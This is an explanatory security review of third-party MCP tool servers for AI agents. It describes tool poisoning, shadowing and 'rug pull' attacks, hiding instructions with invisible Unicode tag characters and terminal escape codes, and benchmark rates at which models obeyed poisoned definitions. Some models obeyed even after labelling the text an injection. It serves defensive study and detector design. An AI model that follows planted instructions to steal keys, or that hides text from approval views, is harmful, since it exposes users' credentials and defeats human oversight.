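# Security review of third-party tool servers for AI agents: hidden text, combined data flows and changes after approval

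## What is a tool server, and what does a reviewer of one see?

A large language model takes in and produces text. On its own it cannot open a file, search a database or send an email. An AI agent is an application that gives such a model a task and carries out the actions the model selects. A tool server is a program that supplies those actions. It sends the application a list of tools and runs the one the model picks. Third parties write many of these servers. Most agents connect to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, says MCP replaces a custom integration for every tool with one shared contract.

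The standard spread quickly. The July 2026 announcement of a new revision reported close to half a billion downloads a month for the main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026), though download counts include automated rebuilds and so don't measure the number of users. A month later, *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) counted 21,643 servers in the whole public MCP registry, the directory where clients look up servers by name. Anyone can publish there, and the registry largely lacks the safeguards that older software registries built up over a decade, such as signatures, proof of origin and automated malware review. Someone therefore has to review each server before trusting it, and what they can examine depends on how an agent uses the server.

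The MCP specification calls the application the host and uses "client" only for the part inside it that connects to one server. Security researchers mostly call the whole application the client, and "client" has that meaning below.

### One session, step by step

*Tools* (2026), the page on tools in the Model Context Protocol specification, gives the example of a weather server with one tool, get_weather, which takes a location as its only argument.

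A session, used here to mean the work from connecting to getting a result, begins when the client connects to the server. If the server runs on the user's own machine, the client usually starts it as a process and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output. If it runs elsewhere, the client sends web requests to its address. Until July 2026, every connection opened with a handshake in which the two sides exchanged protocol versions and capabilities. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the current revision removed the handshake, and with it sessions as a feature of the protocol. Each request now carries the version and the client's capabilities, and a client that wants the server's capabilities in advance can send an optional request, server/discover. Clients still have to work with servers built to earlier revisions, so a reviewer will see both forms.

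Next the client sends a tools/list request, and the server replies with a list of its tools. Each tool has a name, a free-text description, and an input schema, which formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts and can include a description of each one. These fields make up the tool definition. A server may add annotations about how a tool behaves, but clients must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

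The client then shows the user the server and its tools in an approval view, and the user accepts or declines. The specification recommends (SHOULD) but does not require (MUST) that a human always be able to deny a tool call and that the application make clear which tools the model has. The previous revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), stated that the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". Client makers therefore decide what the approval view contains. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, describes the usual view as a single dialog with the tool names and sometimes the descriptions.

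After approval, the client copies the tool definitions into the model's context, the text the model reads before producing its next output, and does so again on every turn. The model needs them there because it relies on each tool's description when choosing which one to use. But the description is free text from a third party, and it sits in the same context as the user's request.

Suppose the user asks about the weather in New York. The model outputs a call with the tool's name and the argument "New York". The client, which may first ask the user to confirm, sends the call to the server as a tools/call request. The server runs its code and returns a result, which in the specification's example is 72°F and partly cloudy. The client adds that result to the context too, and the model then answers the user or calls another tool. Clients should pass error messages to the model in the same way,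 so that it can correct its call. A server can therefore put text in front of the model both in the tool definitions, before any call, and in the results, after each call.

A server is supposed to receive very little from the application. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers, and the full history stays with the application. The server does receive the arguments of each call. The model writes those arguments and can draw on anything in its context, including files it has read and the output of other servers, so the isolation depends on what the model puts in each call.

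### Local and remote servers

A local server is a program on the user's machine. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's guidance for developers, *Security Best Practices*, warns that such a server runs with the same privileges as the client. Those privileges usually include access to the user's files, stored credentials and network. The software company Red Hat says that local MCP servers may execute any code. A malicious one can therefore read a private key itself, without tricking the model into doing so.

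Installing a local server carries its own risk. Some clients offer one-click setup, and a proposal to Model Context Protocol described how such clients could run commands embedded in the configuration without the user seeing them. The protocol's guidance now requires these clients to show the exact, untruncated command and get the user's explicit approval before running it. It also recommends that they run the server in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with few permissions. The user of a local server may therefore have to decide separately whether to run the command, whether to accept the server's tools, and whether to allow a particular call.

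A remote server is reached at a web address and runs nothing on the user's machine. It receives only what the calls contain, plus whatever access to outside accounts the user has granted it. However, the operator controls the code completely and can replace it at any time. Even if the operator publishes source code, an outsider normally cannot confirm that the server runs it. In *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 threats to the protocol, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note that MCP has no mandatory cryptographic identity for servers, so trust rests on a web address or a local path.

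Installed and remote tool servers are both common. Of the 72,606 version records in Kraishan's census, 73.1% listed a package to install and 35.9% listed a remote address. These shares add up to more than 100%, so some records list both. In those cases, a review of the package doesn't cover the remote server that a user might connect to instead.

### What there is to inspect

A review can examine a server's tool definitions, its code and dependencies, its behaviour when it runs, and the package or address its name points to. Who can access each of these varies considerably.

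The tool definitions are the easiest to obtain. Anyone who can connect to the server can send tools/list and read the response without calling any tools. But the specification lets the list vary with the credentials on the request, so a server can show each caller only the tools they may use. A reviewer who connects with a test account may therefore get a different list from the one an employee gets. The registry doesn't help here, because its format has no field for tool definitions and none of its version records contains any.

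Source code is available for only some servers. In the August 2026 snapshot, 79.4% of servers linked to a GitHub repository that Kraishan could identify, but 2,548 of those links were broken, and the study obtained source code for 14,353 servers, or 66.3% of the registry. Even with the repository, a reviewer may not see all the code that runs, because a package can differ from its public source and pulls in dependencies that other people maintain.

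A reviewer needs a running server to observe how it behaves. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of live MCP servers on the internet, argues that only active probing can show whether a server enforces authentication, whether its tools act consistently, and where its access limits lie. Metadata and source code can't settle these questions because the answers depend on how the operator has set the server up. A test run, however, covers only the inputs and the moment the tester chose.

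The last object is the package or address behind the name. It connects the other three to the server that the user will run, because a client resolves the name at installation.

| Object of review | The user | The client maker | The registry operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions | As much as the approval view displays | The full text, as the server sent it to the client | Nothing in the registry's own records |
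| Code and dependencies | Local: the installed files, for those able to read them. Remote: at most what the operator publishes | The same as the user | The package or repository, where the publisher names one |
| Behaviour when run | Results, and confirmation dialogs where the client has them | Every call and result that passes through the client, but not what a remote server does with the data | Nothing, unless the operator runs the server |
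| Package or address | The name, and the command or address if the client displays it | The exact command or address | What the publisher declared for each version |

The middle column describes what the client software handles, but clients do not always check it. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, examined seven clients and found that five did no static validation of the definitions, so they passed the text from tools/list to the model unchecked.

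### The disclosure of April 2025

The attack that led security reviewers to examine tool definitions relies on an older weakness called prompt injection, in which a model follows text from an outside party as if it were an instruction from its user. The text may be in a web page, an email or a document. A model cannot reliably distinguish material it should work on from instructions it should follow. As the software developer Simon Willison puts it, models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens".

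On 1 April 2025, Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer of the security company Invariant Labs pointed out that an MCP server can inject text even if the model never opens a document, because the client delivers the server's definitions to the model. They called prompt injection in a tool definition "tool poisoning". Their example in *MCP Security Notification* (2025) was a tool that adds two numbers. Its description also included instructions for the model to read two private files, send their contents in an extra argument of the tool, and keep the user occupied with an explanation of addition.

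They tried it in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The agent read the editor's MCP configuration file, which often holds credentials for other servers, and the user's SSH key, which logs a developer in to remote machines. It sent both to the server. Cursor asked for confirmation before the call, but the dialog gave a simplified tool name. Even when expanded, it did not show the full arguments, so the key did not appear on screen.

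The code behind this tool adds the two numbers and returns the sum. A reviewer who read only the code would find, at most, an argument with no purpose. The theft happens because the model fills in that argument and the client sends it to the server. Huang and colleagues describe execution as happening on the server and exploitation on the client's side, in the model's reasoning.

In a second test, the researchers connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one that sends email and a malicious one with another adding tool. The adding tool's description contained false rules about how to use the email tool. When the user asked the agent to email a named recipient, the agent sent the email to the attacker's address instead. The attack did not require the agent to call the malicious tool. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. One malicious tool definition can corrupt how the agent uses every other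 server in the same context.

The disclosure shows only that the attack can work. The researchers tested one client with tools they built for the purpose, and they give no success rate. The company also develops security software for agents, which the post recommends. But Huang and colleagues found the same weakness in the approval dialogs of Claude Desktop and another client, Cline, which include all arguments but make the user scroll sideways to read long values. A stolen credential can sit just outside the visible part, and a user who approves dozens of calls a day is unlikely to look for it.

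### Malicious, hijacked and faulty servers

The simplest case is an author who means harm, as the adding tool's author did. Such an author controls all four objects of review and can prepare each for inspection, for instance by publishing tidy code and distributing a package that differs from it. Rashidi models an attacker who controls all definitions and results but cannot run code on the user's machine. That model fits a remote server, but a malicious local server also has the user's permissions.

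Attackers can also compromise a legitimate server. On older software registries, they have taken over a maintainer's account and then published a malicious release under the trusted name, a pattern that Kraishan cites as a model for what may happen to MCP servers. Tampering with a dependency has a similar effect. This case is difficult for a reviewer because the project really does have a long history and satisfied users, and an earlier review may have been correct about the version it covered.

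The remaining case is a server built in good faith that has a fault. Rashidi lists several with entries in the public vulnerability database. A server for controlling Apple's iPhone simulator passed its arguments unfiltered to the command line, so text injected into the model's context could run as a command on the developer's machine. A data-science server let a submitted script break out of its sandbox. A tool's definition can be accurate while the code behind it is unsafe, so a reviewer who reads only definitions will not find such faults. These two do harm only if an outsider exploits them, but other bugs do damage without an attacker. The Model Context Protocol guidance mentions that errors in legitimate servers can cause irrecoverable data loss.

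These cases can be hard to tell apart from the code alone, since an unfiltered command may be a mistake or a deliberate back door. The difference hardly affects the user's immediate safety, but it does affect the response. A maintainer can fix a mistake, while a malicious author has to be removed and a hijacked account has to be recovered.

### Where inspection falls short

Even a conscientious reviewer with access to all four objects faces three gaps.

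A reviewer may not see all the text that the model receives. The client produces the approval view and the model's input separately, and the protocol does not require them to match. A client may cut a description short, as in the dialogs above, or the description may contain characters that are normally invisible.

Reviewing one server at a time also misses harm that arises only when tools from different servers are combined. A tool that reads private email can be safe on its own, and so can a tool that posts to a website, but an agent with both can leak the email by posting it. Willison lists the ingredients as private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out, and notes that MCP tools make them easy to combine.

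The third is that a server can change after the check. Model Context Protocol allows a server's set of tools to change and recommends that the server notify clients when it does. According to Rashidi, the notification only prompts the client to fetch the new list, and the protocol doesn't require the client to ask the user for approval again. Invariant Labs named the hostile version of this a "rug pull", in which the server presents a harmless definition for approval and later substitutes a harmful one. The operator of a remote server can also change the code behind a tool without changing its definition, in which case there is no new list to fetch.

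## How can a tool definition hide text from people but not from the model?

Fonts, layout rules and available space affect what the user sees in an approval view, but not what the model receives. Someone writing a tool definition can therefore hide text from the user by using characters that are normally invisible, adding codes that rearrange the screen, or writing more than the view displays.

### One letter, two routes

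Unicode, the standard that almost all software uses for text, gives each character a number called a code point. The letter e has the code point U+0065, and UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text, stores it as a single byte, 65. Unicode also has a block of tag characters that mirrors the ordinary Latin letters, digits and punctuation. The tag character for e is U+E0065, which UTF-8 stores as four bytes, F3 A0 81 A5.

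Suppose a server sends a description containing U+E0065. The client accepts the character's four bytes because they are valid UTF-8. To draw the approval view, the client's rendering software looks for a glyph, the shape a font supplies for a character. For U+E0065 it normally draws nothing and leaves no gap. The model's copy goes to a tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model processes. A tokenizer doesn't look up glyphs, so it handles U+E0065 like any other input. Rashidi built a tool whose description appeared to be three words about formatting code, while the model's copy also contained an instruction to leak data.

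### Why the screen stays blank

Rashidi attributes the blank space to missing fonts and marks U+E0065 as unassigned in one table. The Unicode Standard gives a different reason, and its chapter *Special Areas and Format Characters* says the block contains 97 assigned characters. They were originally meant to mark the language of a text. The Unicode Consortium later dropped that use and, in version 9.0 of the standard, gave the characters a new role in emoji. Only U+E0001 is still deprecated.

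Tag characters don't appear on screen because Unicode classes them as "default ignorable". The Unicode Consortium's *Display of Unsupported Characters* recommends that rendering software make such characters invisible, with no width, if it doesn't support them. Other unsupported characters, apart from spaces, should appear as a "missing glyph", often an empty box. Installing more fonts therefore won't reliably make tag characters visible.

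A filter for hidden tag characters should test for the "default ignorable" property. A filter that rejects unassigned code points lets through 97 of the tag block's 128 positions, including the counterpart of every ordinary letter, and one that rejects deprecated characters stops only one.

### Other ways to hide text

Many other characters can be invisible. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025), a study of hidden marks in documents, describes a test of all 235 characters in Unicode's "control" and "format" categories in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. Of these characters, 130 had no visible effect in any of the three. Whether a character is visible depends on the program, so one client may hide a character that another displays.

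Zero-width characters control where a line may break or how neighbouring letters join. Two of them can serve as binary digits, and eight digits can encode one hidden letter. A model has to work out that code before it can read the text, whereas each tag character corresponds directly to a letter.

Variation selectors set the form of the character before them, such as the coloured or plain version of an emoji. They are combining characters, so a scanner that checks only the two categories in that test will miss them. Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026), in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, report that outside specifications already propose using them to attach invisible data to plain text.

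Direction controls exist for documents that mix left-to-right and right-to-left scripts. They leave the letters visible but can change their displayed order, so the reviewer may read a different sentence from the one in the model's input.

Coding agents often run in a terminal, where escape codes can also hide text. An escape code is a control character followed by ordinary printable ones, which the terminal treats together as a command to change a colour or move the cursor. *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025), a report by the security company Trail of Bits, explains how these codes can disguise instructions in a tool description. In April 2025, version 0.2.76 of Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line agent, did not filter them from tool descriptions or output, but this finding may not hold for current versions.

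A similar fault turned up in another agent almost a year later. CVE Reports' *ANSI Escape Sequence Injection in OpenClaw ACP Prompts* (2026) describes a command-line client for the agent OpenClaw that did not strip cursor-moving codes from tool metadata. An attacker could use them to redraw a security prompt and trick the user into authorising a malicious command. The advisory rates the fault's severity at 5.3 out of 10, which seems low for a fault in a prompt meant to protect the user. Unlike invisible characters, which can only add text that the user doesn't see, escape codes can also change what the client has written on the screen. However, the text they conceal is in ordinary letters, so a keyword filter can still find it.

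A tool's author may not need special characters to hide text if the approval dialog shortens or omits descriptions. In the clients covered by Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025), the full description entered the model's context as soon as the client connected to the server. *The Invisible Payload* (2026) reports that OpenAI's command-line agent, Codex CLI, shows each tool's name, description and schema, which is more than many clients show.

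A short dialog can easily omit the input schema, but the model reads each argument's description and default value. One of Rashidi's test tools had a harmless description, but the text for its only argument contained a request for the entire conversation, including any credentials. The test program called this tool with a dummy credential, and the server recorded the credential. In another tool, an argument's default value switched off the sandbox of a test runner.

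### What passed in Rashidi's experiment

Rashidi tested eight techniques with a working client and server that exchanged real protocol messages. For each technique, the test program recorded whether the harmful text reached the data a client passes to the model, whether a keyword filter missed it, and whether it was invisible in a simulated approval view. The tests also showed that the protocol never forced a new approval after a change.

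All eight techniques got their text into the model's context. Four passed the filter, and of those, only the tag characters were invisible in the simulated view.

| Where the text sits | Techniques | Passed the filter | Invisible in the simulated view | When a user could see it in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool description | 3 | 1 | 1 | At approval, if the client displays full descriptions |
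| Input schema | 2 | 2 | 0 | At approval, if the client displays the schema |
| Tool name | 1 | 1 | 0 | At approval |
| Error message | 1 | 0 | 0 | After a call, if at all |
| Definition changed after approval | 1 | 0 | 0 | Only if the client displays the new definition |

The last column follows from the order of events in a session, and it changes how the count of one in eight should be read. Rashidi's simulated view was the raw text with invisible characters removed. It displayed everything else in full, so the tag characters were the only technique that would have got past a reviewer who read it all. Real clients show less. If a dialog lists only tool names, the user sees none of the three descriptions and neither of the two schemas. The error message and the changed definition don't exist yet at the time of approval. The user would therefore see only one of the eight techniques, a tool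 that borrows the name of a trusted one.

The deliberately simple filter flagged text that contained both a commanding phrase and a sensitive term, such as a reference to passwords. It flagged none of 25 harmless descriptions, but Rashidi wrote those by hand, and with a sample that small the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 11%.

Rashidi repeated the test with three server libraries to check that the results did not depend on any one of them, and reported agreement in "32/32" cells. The paper describes these cells as covering three libraries and eight techniques, which would give 24. The number 32 fits eight techniques with four observations each, compared across the libraries. Since the paper gives identical results for all three libraries, the error seems to be in its description of the count. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because two of the libraries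 belong to the same official software kit, all three do little more here than pass strings along, and none of them helps draw an approval view.

The study also did not test any commercial client, and the only invisible encoding it used was the tag block. It tested whether the text reached a model, but not whether the model would act on it.

### Do models read and obey hidden characters?

Security researchers have reported since 2024 that several leading models follow instructions written in tag characters, according to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026). The best measurements come from *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026), which gave five models trivia questions with an invisible instruction to reply with a different word. A model counted as having followed the instruction if its output contained the hidden answer and not the correct one. Graves used tag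 characters and zero-width characters, with and without hints about how to decode them. Each model was tested with and without a tool for running Python code, and usually answered each question three times in each condition. The study graded 8,308 outputs.

| Model | Obeyed without the code tool | Obeyed with the code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
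| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

These rates combine all encodings and hint levels. A ranking elsewhere in the paper gives lower figures under the label "tools ON", but they are within about three points of the average of the two columns here. With the code tool, models could write a short program to decode the characters, and when they followed the hidden text, their output typically contained one.

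Most of the effect depended on hints. With neither hints nor the code tool, no model obeyed more than 1.1% of the time. With the tool alone, the rate was between 0% and 11%. It reached 98–100% for the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) pointed to the hidden characters.

The low and high figures both matter for tool servers. A hidden instruction in a web page usually arrives without a hint, but a tool server also controls the visible text of its definitions, and Graves counts tool descriptions among the places where an attacker could supply a hint. However, a visible hint gives the reviewer something to find, since an ordinary weather tool has no reason to discuss code points. The experiment also put its hints in the system prompt and did not test whether a hint in a tool definition works as well.

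The encoding also mattered. With the code tool and hints, Claude Opus 4 obeyed instructions hidden in tag characters 100% of the time and those in zero-width characters 48–68% of the time. GPT-5.2 obeyed 69–70% of the zero-width instructions but almost none of the tag ones, so a test using only tag characters would have made it look safe. Graves suspects differences in tokenizers or training data. A filter at the model provider that removed tag characters would also explain GPT-5.2's result, and the test can't distinguish these explanations.

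All five models now have successors, and replying with a harmless word is very different from sending someone a private key. Phrasing the hidden text as an open attack lowered the obedience rate from 32.0% to 23.9% in Claude Opus 4 and from 11.8% to 6.1% in GPT-5.2, but raised it from 43.7% to 59.6% in Claude Sonnet 4. I would not rely on models refusing to follow hidden text as a defence, because the rate varies so much by model, wording and encoding.

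### A detector, step by step

A weather tool's description might contain the Scottish flag emoji and a Persian translation, and end with a full stop followed by forty tag characters. A useful detector has to report those forty characters without rejecting the flag or the Persian.

The scan should run on the strings the client has decoded from the server's message, because JSON, the message format, lets a sender write a character as an escape sequence. It has to cover every string the model will read: tool names, descriptions, the argument descriptions and default values inside the schema, and later the results and error messages. It should also check whole code points, because some programming languages store U+E0065 as two 16-bit units, and a check on each unit separately won't recognise it.

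The detector then looks up each code point and records any that are default ignorable. Control characters need a separate rule, because the default-ignorable property doesn't include the escape character. That rule can allow tabs and line breaks.

All this has to happen before normalisation, a step that many filters apply first. Normalisation is meant to give equivalent strings a single binary form (Whistler, 2025, *Unicode Normalization Forms*). One variant, NFKC, helps a keyword search by, for example, turning wide Latin letters into ordinary ones. It replaces only characters for which Unicode defines an equivalent, and tag characters have none, so U+E0065 comes out of NFKC unchanged. Rashidi's filter applied NFKC, then searched for words in ordinary letters and found nothing. A related operation, NFKC_Casefold, does delete default ignorable characters, but that can make matters worse because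 the scanner then approves a cleaned copy while the client sends the original to the model.

Tag characters also have legitimate uses, such as flags for regions. The Unicode Consortium's *Language Tagging and Tag Characters* explains that such a flag starts with a particular emoji and ends with U+E007F, the cancel tag. The Scottish flag has five tag letters between the two. The detector can accept it after comparing the whole sequence with the list of valid flags. Checking only the start and the end would let through any text placed between them. The forty characters after the full stop follow no emoji, so they fail this check.

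Joiners are harder to filter because legitimate text uses them. Persian needs the zero-width non-joiner to keep certain letters apart, Indic scripts use both joiners to select letter forms, and many emoji are made of several others linked by joiners. Graves therefore warns against removing them all. Freytag and colleagues propose a more precise test, which lists eight signs that a default ignorable character is misplaced. One is a character that repeats the one before it, such as two joiners in a row. That rule would catch the zero-width encoding in Graves's test, because eight binary digits almost always include a repeat. The list also covers tag characters outside a valid emoji and variation selectors without a suitable character before them.

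The proposal allows a variation selector after any suitable character, even if the pair has no defined meaning, so that older software can cope with pairs that Unicode adds later. A scanner for tool definitions can be stricter. It can compare each pair with the published lists and report any that aren't listed.

The right response to invisible characters depends on how suspicious they are. A run of tag characters outside a flag emoji has no good reason to be in a tool definition, so the client can refuse the definition. A single odd joiner in Persian text calls for a visible mark and a closer look. Silently removing invisible characters keeps hidden text from the model, but it destroys the evidence that someone put it there and can damage legitimate text. The Unicode Consortium warns that removing the characters that mark annotations can reverse the meaning of a passage. Neither Rashidi nor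 Graves measured how often real tool definitions contain invisible characters, so the false positive rate of a detector for them remains unknown.

### An approval view that matches the model's input

A detector reports only what its rules cover. Rashidi proposes a more general remedy, a "byte-faithful" approval view that shows exactly what the model receives. If the view can't display a character, it must put a visible mark in its place or refuse the definition.

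Rashidi compares this mark with the empty boxes that browsers draw for characters missing from their fonts. The comparison is a little misleading, because the standard's advice on boxes exempts default ignorable characters, which are the ones that cause the problem. A client maker therefore has to write code to make them visible. Few users can read literal bytes such as F3 A0 81 A5, so a better label would name the character. For tag characters, the client could print the hidden sentence in ordinary letters, clearly marked as hidden.

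The idea can be tested if "faithful" means that two different definitions never look the same on screen. A client maker can change one code point in a definition and check that the approval view changes too. This test would expose invisible characters, reordered text and truncation, whichever encoding an attacker used. It would also expose identical-looking letters from different alphabets, which matter most in tool names. The client would need to add a mark to distinguish those letters.

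| Method of hiding | What a faithful view would do | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Tag and zero-width characters, variation selectors | Label each one, or print the decoded text | Legitimate uses also produce labels |
| Direction controls | Label them and keep the stored order | Arabic and Hebrew become harder to read |
| Terminal escape codes | Print the code as text, so that the terminal doesn't act on it | Little, if the client does this everywhere |
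| Shortened or omitted text | Display all of it, including the schema | The user may not read it |
| Text in results and error messages | Nothing, because it arrives later | The client has to check it separately |
| A definition changed after approval | Nothing, unless the client asks again | Depends on a new approval |

Rashidi did not build such a view or test it with users, and knew of no mainstream client that replaced these characters with visible marks. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) announced mcp-context-protector, a partial fix for escape codes that wraps the connection to a server and can clean terminal control characters out of its text. The cleaning is optional, so users need to know about the problem to be protected.

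A change to the Unicode standard may eventually make part of this work unnecessary. Freytag and colleagues want rendering software to draw misplaced default ignorable characters as missing glyphs, partly to prevent prompt injection across documents. They proposed this for Unicode 18.0, which the Unicode Consortium (2026) planned to release on 15 September 2026. The draft summary in the Consortium's *Unicode 18.0.0* (2026) lists new requirements for variation selectors but doesn't mention tag characters. Even a rule that covered both kinds of character would help only after terminals, browsers and editors adopted it, and users would see an empty box without knowing which character it stood for.

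The main objection to a faithful view is that people may not read it carefully, which is a fair reason not to rely on the view alone. Trail of Bits calls it a faulty assumption that humans provide a reliable layer of defence, and points out that many code editors let users turn on automatic execution of commands. A server with thirty tools and long schemas could fill many screens, and few users would read them all. A client can refuse clear cases automatically and show the full text only for uncertain ones. A company's security team, which may review a server once on behalf of thousands of employees, has more reason to read every line than any single user does, but it can do so only if the client or a separate tool gives it the same text that the model will get. The reviewer still has to recognise harmful instructions written in ordinary, visible words.

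## How well do models and scanners catch harmful instructions in tool definitions?

A user who skims the approval view may accept a definition with a harmful instruction in plain English. The attack can still fail if the model doesn't follow the instruction or a scanner flags the definition before the model receives it. Researchers have measured both defenses and found protection ranging from nearly complete to none.

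### How often models obeyed in 2025

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test of tool poisoning. The researchers took 353 tools from 45 working MCP servers and used language models to help write poisoned definitions to accompany them. The paper's text gives 1,348 test cases, but its table of attack types adds up to 1,497. In each case, the model received one poisoned definition alongside a server's real ones, plus a harmless request such as creating a file. The researchers recorded which tool the model chose and with which arguments. They counted an attack as successful if the model tried to use one of the legitimate tools for the harmful action.

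Across 20 configurations of 16 models, attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8%, and one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models had the lowest, 5.1%.

A low attack success rate didn't mean that the model had recognised the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused more often than any other model, but still in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model usually carried on with the user's request. In 18.9% of failures, it called the poisoned tool directly. The benchmark counts these as failures because the call would be easy to notice, but they are hardly safe for the user.

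Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their evidence on reasoning supports this, as the attack success rate against Qwen3-32B rose from 23.7% to 58.5% when they switched on its reasoning mode. The evidence on size is weaker, since the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one with reasoning on or off.

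The most effective attacks, which succeeded 46.7% of the time, changed an argument in a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email. The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers constructed the attack text. When they reused texts another benchmark had designed for tool results, the rate for one model fell from 41.8% to 0.1%. A low success rate in a test may therefore only mean that the attacks were weak.

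### Poisoned tools that the agent never calls

In implicit tool poisoning, as in Invariant Labs' shadowing attack, the agent doesn't have to call the malicious tool. The poisoned definition leads the agent to misuse a legitimate tool that has more privileges. For example, the agent might overwrite a file when the user asked it to read a different one.

Several other checks fail in this case. A confirmation dialog names the trusted tool, the malicious server's code contains nothing harmful, and a monitor that watches only calls to that server records nothing. The remaining signs of the attack are the text of the definition and the mismatch between the user's request and what the agent does with its trusted tools.

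In *MCP-ITP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the hand-written definitions in the 548 MCPTox cases of this type with automatically generated ones. The attacks then succeeded more often in all 12 model configurations, with success rates from 7.4% to 84.2%.

The top figure is for GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model for which two papers report very different results. Li and colleagues report that the hand-written definitions succeeded 48.2% of the time, whereas the MCPTox paper gives 1.2% to 6.8% for the same type of attack. The two papers roughly agree on the other 11 configurations. The 82.9% for o1-mini is therefore a safer figure for the upper end.

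### The models of 2026

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. In July 2026, *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested 18 models with 45 attacks. The researchers ran each model through 11 agent frameworks (software libraries for building agents) and through OpenAI's plain programming interface. The agent had access to a folder with a planted secret, and a web server run by the researchers logged any data sent to it. Of the runs that produced a verdict, 22.9% counted as successful attacks.

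| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models resisted the attacks far better than its older models did, while Mistral's newer large model did worse than its predecessor. Some models now recognise the attack. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of 530 runs and cited the poisoned description. But in four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model called the text a prompt injection and still made the harmful call.

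In the study, the planted secret demonstrably reached the researchers' web server in only 255 of the 2,113 successful attacks. This count understates the danger, because in about half of the successes the agent called a dummy tool that recorded the request without forwarding it. The attacks also follow published techniques, so some models' training data may have included similar ones. A real attacker would pick whatever works best against a given model, whereas an average over 45 attacks includes many weak ones. For example, text in an invisible Unicode encoding never succeeded in 209 runs, while the most effective class of attack succeeded in 51.9%.

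DeepSeek-R1's low rate is especially doubtful because the same model had a rate of 70.9% in MCPTox. *When the Manual Lies* (2026), which ran 32 attacks five times each on eight models, also reports rates between 81% and 98% for DeepSeek-R1 in three categories: command execution, code injection and leaks of sensitive information. One possible reason for the gap is that Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how well each model completed its tasks without an attack. A model that is bad at calling tools will also fail to call them for an attacker. A model's rate on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its rate on another.

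The frameworks added almost no protection. None of them inspected tool descriptions, and nine of the 12 setups had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. One exception, Pydantic AI, had a rate of 16.6% because it does not allow two tools to be registered with the same name. This rule blocked 14 of the 45 attacks before the model received anything, but it may also reject legitimate servers that share a tool name.

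Making models better at resisting malicious instructions doesn't stop attacks that contain no instructions. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with two older models on WebMCP, a related interface through which web pages offer tools to agents. Attacks that relied on the wording of a tool's description were less effective against the newer models in three of five conditions. Attacks that relied only on a malicious tool being available still succeeded 94–100% of the time, since an agent will probably use a tool that looks right for the job.

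### Scanners that look for patterns

A scanner examines a tool definition separately from the agent. Its recall is the share of malicious items it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Judging a scanner requires both figures, since one that flags everything has perfect recall but also a 100% false positive rate.

The simplest scanners compare a tool definition's text with a list of patterns, such as a command followed by the name of a tool or a web address. They are fast, run locally, give the same answer each time and can report which rule matched. But the same harmful instruction can be worded in many ways, so someone has to keep adding rules.

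In its local mode, version 4.8.1 of Cisco's MCP Scanner checks tool descriptions and input schemas against ten sets of rules written in YARA, a pattern language that malware analysts use. It raises an alarm if any rule matches. The scanner can also send definitions to a language model for analysis.

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, tested the local mode on recordings of 1,871 agent sessions. The sessions used 31 real servers that the researchers had modified to imitate compromised packages. The scanner flagged 116 of the 731 sessions in which an attack took effect, a recall of 15.9%. It also flagged 16.3% of the other 1,140 sessions.

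Flagging 16% of sessions at random would work just as well. An attack had taken effect in about 38% of the flagged sessions, compared with 39.1% of all sessions, so an alarm would not help an analyst find the affected ones.

However, much of the low recall was unavoidable for scanners that read only the tool list. Of the 82 malicious modifications, 52 changed only the server's code and left its tool list byte-for-byte identical, so such a scanner has to give the clean and tampered versions the same verdict. If the sessions were spread evenly over the modifications, even a perfect scanner of this kind could have caught only about 37% of the attacks.

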